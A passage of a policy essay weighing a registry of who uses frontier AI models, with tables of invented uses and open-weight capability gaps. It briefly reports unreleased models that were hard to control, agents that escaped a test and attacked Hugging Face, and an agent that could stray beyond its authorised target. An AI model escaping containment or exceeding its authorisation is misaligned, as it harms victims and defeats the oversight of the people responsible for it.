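Other providers would see a refusal or suspension only after someone had checked it against new evidence, which would greatly reduce false alarms. The provider that made the decision would have to tell the customer why. The customer could then appeal to an office independent of both that provider and the registry. The office would have ten working days to decide and could withdraw the warning from every provider at once.

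Intelligence agencies would probably want an exemption for their own use of the models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions involving frontier systems, in which officials could classify the content of a record but not its existence. The same rule would work for an access registry. A congressional committee could at least count the secret entries, even if the public could not read them.

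### Seven uses of a model

This table applies the rules to seven invented uses in a single month:

| Use | Resulting entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks a chat app about organic chemistry | None: a standard model, far below the limit | Everything |
| An insurer's staff process claims with an internal tool | The insurer and its parent; Fable 5.2; 140 billion tokens; cloud platform; "business administration" | Which employees used it, and on whose claims |
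| A software company sells a research tool to law firms | The software company; Gemini 4 Argon; 120 billion tokens; direct; "legal services" | The law firms and their clients |
| A reseller serves 50,000 customers | The reseller; Gemini 4 Carbon; 900 billion tokens; direct; "resale" | All 50,000 customers and their purposes |
| A security firm's agent makes 40,000 calls in a night to test a bank's network | The firm; Mythos 5.2; 2 billion tokens; direct; "authorised security testing"; name of the approver | Which network the agent attacked, and how |
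| A criminal runs an open-weight model on his own machines | None | Everything |
| A developer's staff use an unreleased model | None: there is no customer | Everything |

The registry would be most informative about the insurer, which is probably the least likely of the seven to cause serious harm.

The security firm's agent chose what to try next thousands of times without asking anyone, and the registry entry would not show those choices. The entry would be the same if the agent had strayed from the bank's network into a hospital's, or if an intruder had started it with a stolen login. Approval for an agent may specify little more than who can start it, whereas a prescription also specifies the drug and the dose.

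The gap in the reseller's entry is easier to fix, because a law could make resellers report their own large customers. The 2024 cloud proposal would have placed a similar duty on foreign resellers. Honest resellers could probably comply. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, already publishes token counts for each model. According to its *LLM Rankings*, its most popular model, from DeepSeek, processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week in early December. That is about a quarter of the rate of Google's direct traffic. But the resellers who opened thousands of false accounts with Anthropic would presumably lie to a registry too.

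### Models that anyone can download

A registry could record some use of open-weight models. The three most popular models on OpenRouter are open-weight models from Chinese companies, and they have to run on a host's servers. A law could require those hosts to report their customers, as it would require closed providers to.

A person who runs the model privately leaves no record with anyone else. The developer cannot see the use, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

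How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI has measured the gap in hacking ability, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has measured the gaps in hacking and overall ability. The research group Epoch AI tracks both gaps in *Open-weight models*.

| Tester | Open-weight models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
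| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The overall gap in May was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The October figure is the latest, but the testers used different methods, so it does not show that the gap has widened since July. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

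Models that trail by half a year can still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Open-weight models are also cheap. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

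A registry could help keep the newest hacking abilities from a known attacker for perhaps six months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and six months is enough to fix a lot of software. The attacker could then switch to an open-weight model, much as some opioid users switched to heroin, but at a lower price and with no extra danger to himself.

Some honest customers would switch too. A security firm that did not want its name in a government file could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines. If an intruder then stole the firm's login, no provider would be watching for misuse.

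### Models that never reach customers

The most powerful models may have no customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

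Unreleased models have already had large effects outside the companies. Some carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic mathematician used another to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

Staff can also use an unreleased model in their daily work for months. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed a model it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data.

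A law could require developers to file an entry for themselves, listing the model, the tokens used each month and the number of staff with access. Officials would learn of unannounced models and see how quickly internal use was growing. The registry would add little else, because the customer field would contain the developer's own name every month. In the Hugging Face attack, agents escaped from a test, and a record of who had started it would not have stopped them.

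Officials need to know what such a model did and how well the developer contained it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is better suited to providing this information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The paper also recommends that California ensure developers report enough about serious incidents.

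Mills also mentions the possibility that companies will keep their strongest models for internal use and sell outsiders products for fields such as science and mathematics. A customer might then buy a finished analysis instead of tokens. The registry could still record the customer's name and purpose, but it would need another measure of volume.

### What a purpose field can establish

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, so the registry would have trouble telling them apart, whether customers declared their purpose or software inferred it from their prompts.

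The Firefox attacks are a good example. When developers repair a flaw, they may publish the new code before everyone has the update. A model can compare the old and new code, identify the flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender does this to find out which of her company's computers are at risk and to check that the repair works, while an attacker does it to break into computers without the update. Both could use identical prompts. The difference is whether the owner of the computers agreed, which may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

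The problem extends well beyond browsers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but could also help with attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attack code. Hugging Face used the same model to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

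Clio is Anthropic's tool for inferring what people use a model for. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Other software groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group. Clio discards very small groups so that analysts do not see topics that only a few people discussed. In a 2024 paper, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

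Clio performs well at estimating how common a topic is across many conversations, but a registry would need to record each customer's purpose. Clio's privacy protections exist partly to prevent anyone from linking conversations to individual customers in this way. Topics also don't show intention, since Clio could accurately describe both a defender's and an attacker's requests as "finding flaws in software".

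Ansari describes a way to infer the type of work without keeping any text. Some large models send each request through only a few of their internal parts, called experts. A log of the active experts might distinguish between types of work such as coding and recalling facts. None of the four providers Ansari examined offers customers such a log, and the log would not distinguish attack from defence.

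A declared purpose is the better choice for a registry because nobody has to read the prompts and a reviewer can check the declaration, for example by calling a security tester's client.

Declaring a purpose also creates an obligation. Under OpenAI's terms for its vetted cyber programme, customers must notify the company immediately if they learn of, or reasonably suspect, use outside the approved purpose. OpenAI may then suspend or end their access without a refund. A provider can therefore act on a false declaration without proving that the customer planned a crime. But, as with the diagnosis codes in Ohio, a false declaration that nobody checks will stay in the database.

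### Who can refuse

Most AI use has no equivalent of the prescriber, who can refuse a patient oxycodone. The AI provider's software may block a particular request, but no professional has considered whether the user needs the model.

Vetted-access programmes partly fill this role. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people who do more to prove they are legitimate defenders, and companies can apply for access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. IT Brief New Zealand reported that approved work includes analysing malware and checking that fixes work.

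Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey should make stolen passwords much less useful to an attacker. Members who do not set one up can keep using ChatGPT but lose the extra abilities.

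OpenAI can refuse applicants to these programmes, but it assesses the customer, while a doctor decides on each prescription. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is the DEA registration that allows a doctor to prescribe controlled drugs at all. Once approved, a security tester decides what to ask the model, rather like a doctor who prescribes for himself.

OpenAI also earns money from the customers it approves. An ordinary doctor does not profit from each tablet a pharmacy sells, and Florida's pill mills showed that prescribers can overprescribe when they have a financial interest in doing so. An AI provider does have reasons to be careful, since a disaster involving an approved customer would badly damage it. OpenAI says that its identity and purpose checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It does not appear to have published how many applicants it turns down, so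 outsiders cannot tell how strict the checks are.

An independent reviewer may be easier to find in biology. In 2025 OpenAI announced a programme that gave vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5. Many research institutions already have a biosafety committee that reviews risky experiments, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. A committee could confirm that a project exists and needs the model. Unlike the provider, it would not lose a sale by refusing, but its members often work for the same institution as the researcher.

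In security testing, the owner of the network could fill this role. A bank normally signs a contract before a testing firm attacks its systems, and it has a strong reason to object if the firm goes too far. The registry's approval field should therefore name the bank or the biosafety committee as well as the provider's reviewer.

Most AI use would still have no equivalent of a prescriber. No committee could approve the questions of a billion people, and few of those questions are dangerous enough to justify requiring approval.

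### The case for a narrow registry

The strongest case is for a registry that covers only restricted versions of models. Entries for large users of standard models would mostly name well-known companies and give officials little reason to act, so the government could leave them out without losing much.

Customers of restricted versions have already told a provider who they are and what they want to do. The registry would pass on a small part of that information and collect nothing about ordinary people in chat apps. In return, it would close a gap between providers. Without it, a firm that OpenAI suspended for attacking a hospital could take the same documents to Google the next day. If Google had to search the registry before granting access, it would see the suspension once someone had confirmed it. The state databases had the most effect on doctor shopping when doctors had to search them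 at a similar point.

The US government has already used a secret list and secret criteria to influence who gets early access to frontier models, and a registry could replace that with something better. Investors and executives told Axios in June that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) concluded that access was becoming too valuable to leave to "opaque government discretion". A registry with published criteria, a log of searches and an independent appeal would give a rejected security company answers it cannot get now.

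### The case against it

The registry would mostly record people who cooperate. An attacker could use a false identity, borrow an approved customer's account or download an open-weight model. The registry would also not cover the developers' own strongest models. The government would hold a directory of organisations with access to the most powerful hacking tools, and a foreign intelligence service that stole it would know whose logins to target.

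The registry would also make it easier for the government to cut people off. The June order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days and affected so many customers that the government faced pressure to settle quickly. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its lost access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. With a registry, officials could order providers to drop a dozen named customers and leave everyone else alone. Such an order would cause far less disruption, so it might last much longer.

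The registry's gaps could also be used to argue for wider controls. Open-weight models would be the obvious way around it, so officials who wanted it to work would have a reason to restrict them. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies. Those companies could also more easily afford the staff to run a registry's checks than a new competitor could.

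Perhaps the most practical objection to a registry is that its useful part, checking whether another company has suspended an applicant, may not require a government database. Only a few companies sell restricted versions of frontier models, so each could ask the others directly. A law could require them to answer truthfully and give the applicant an independent appeal. The government would then need to see a customer's name only if the customer appealed or a court ordered its disclosure.
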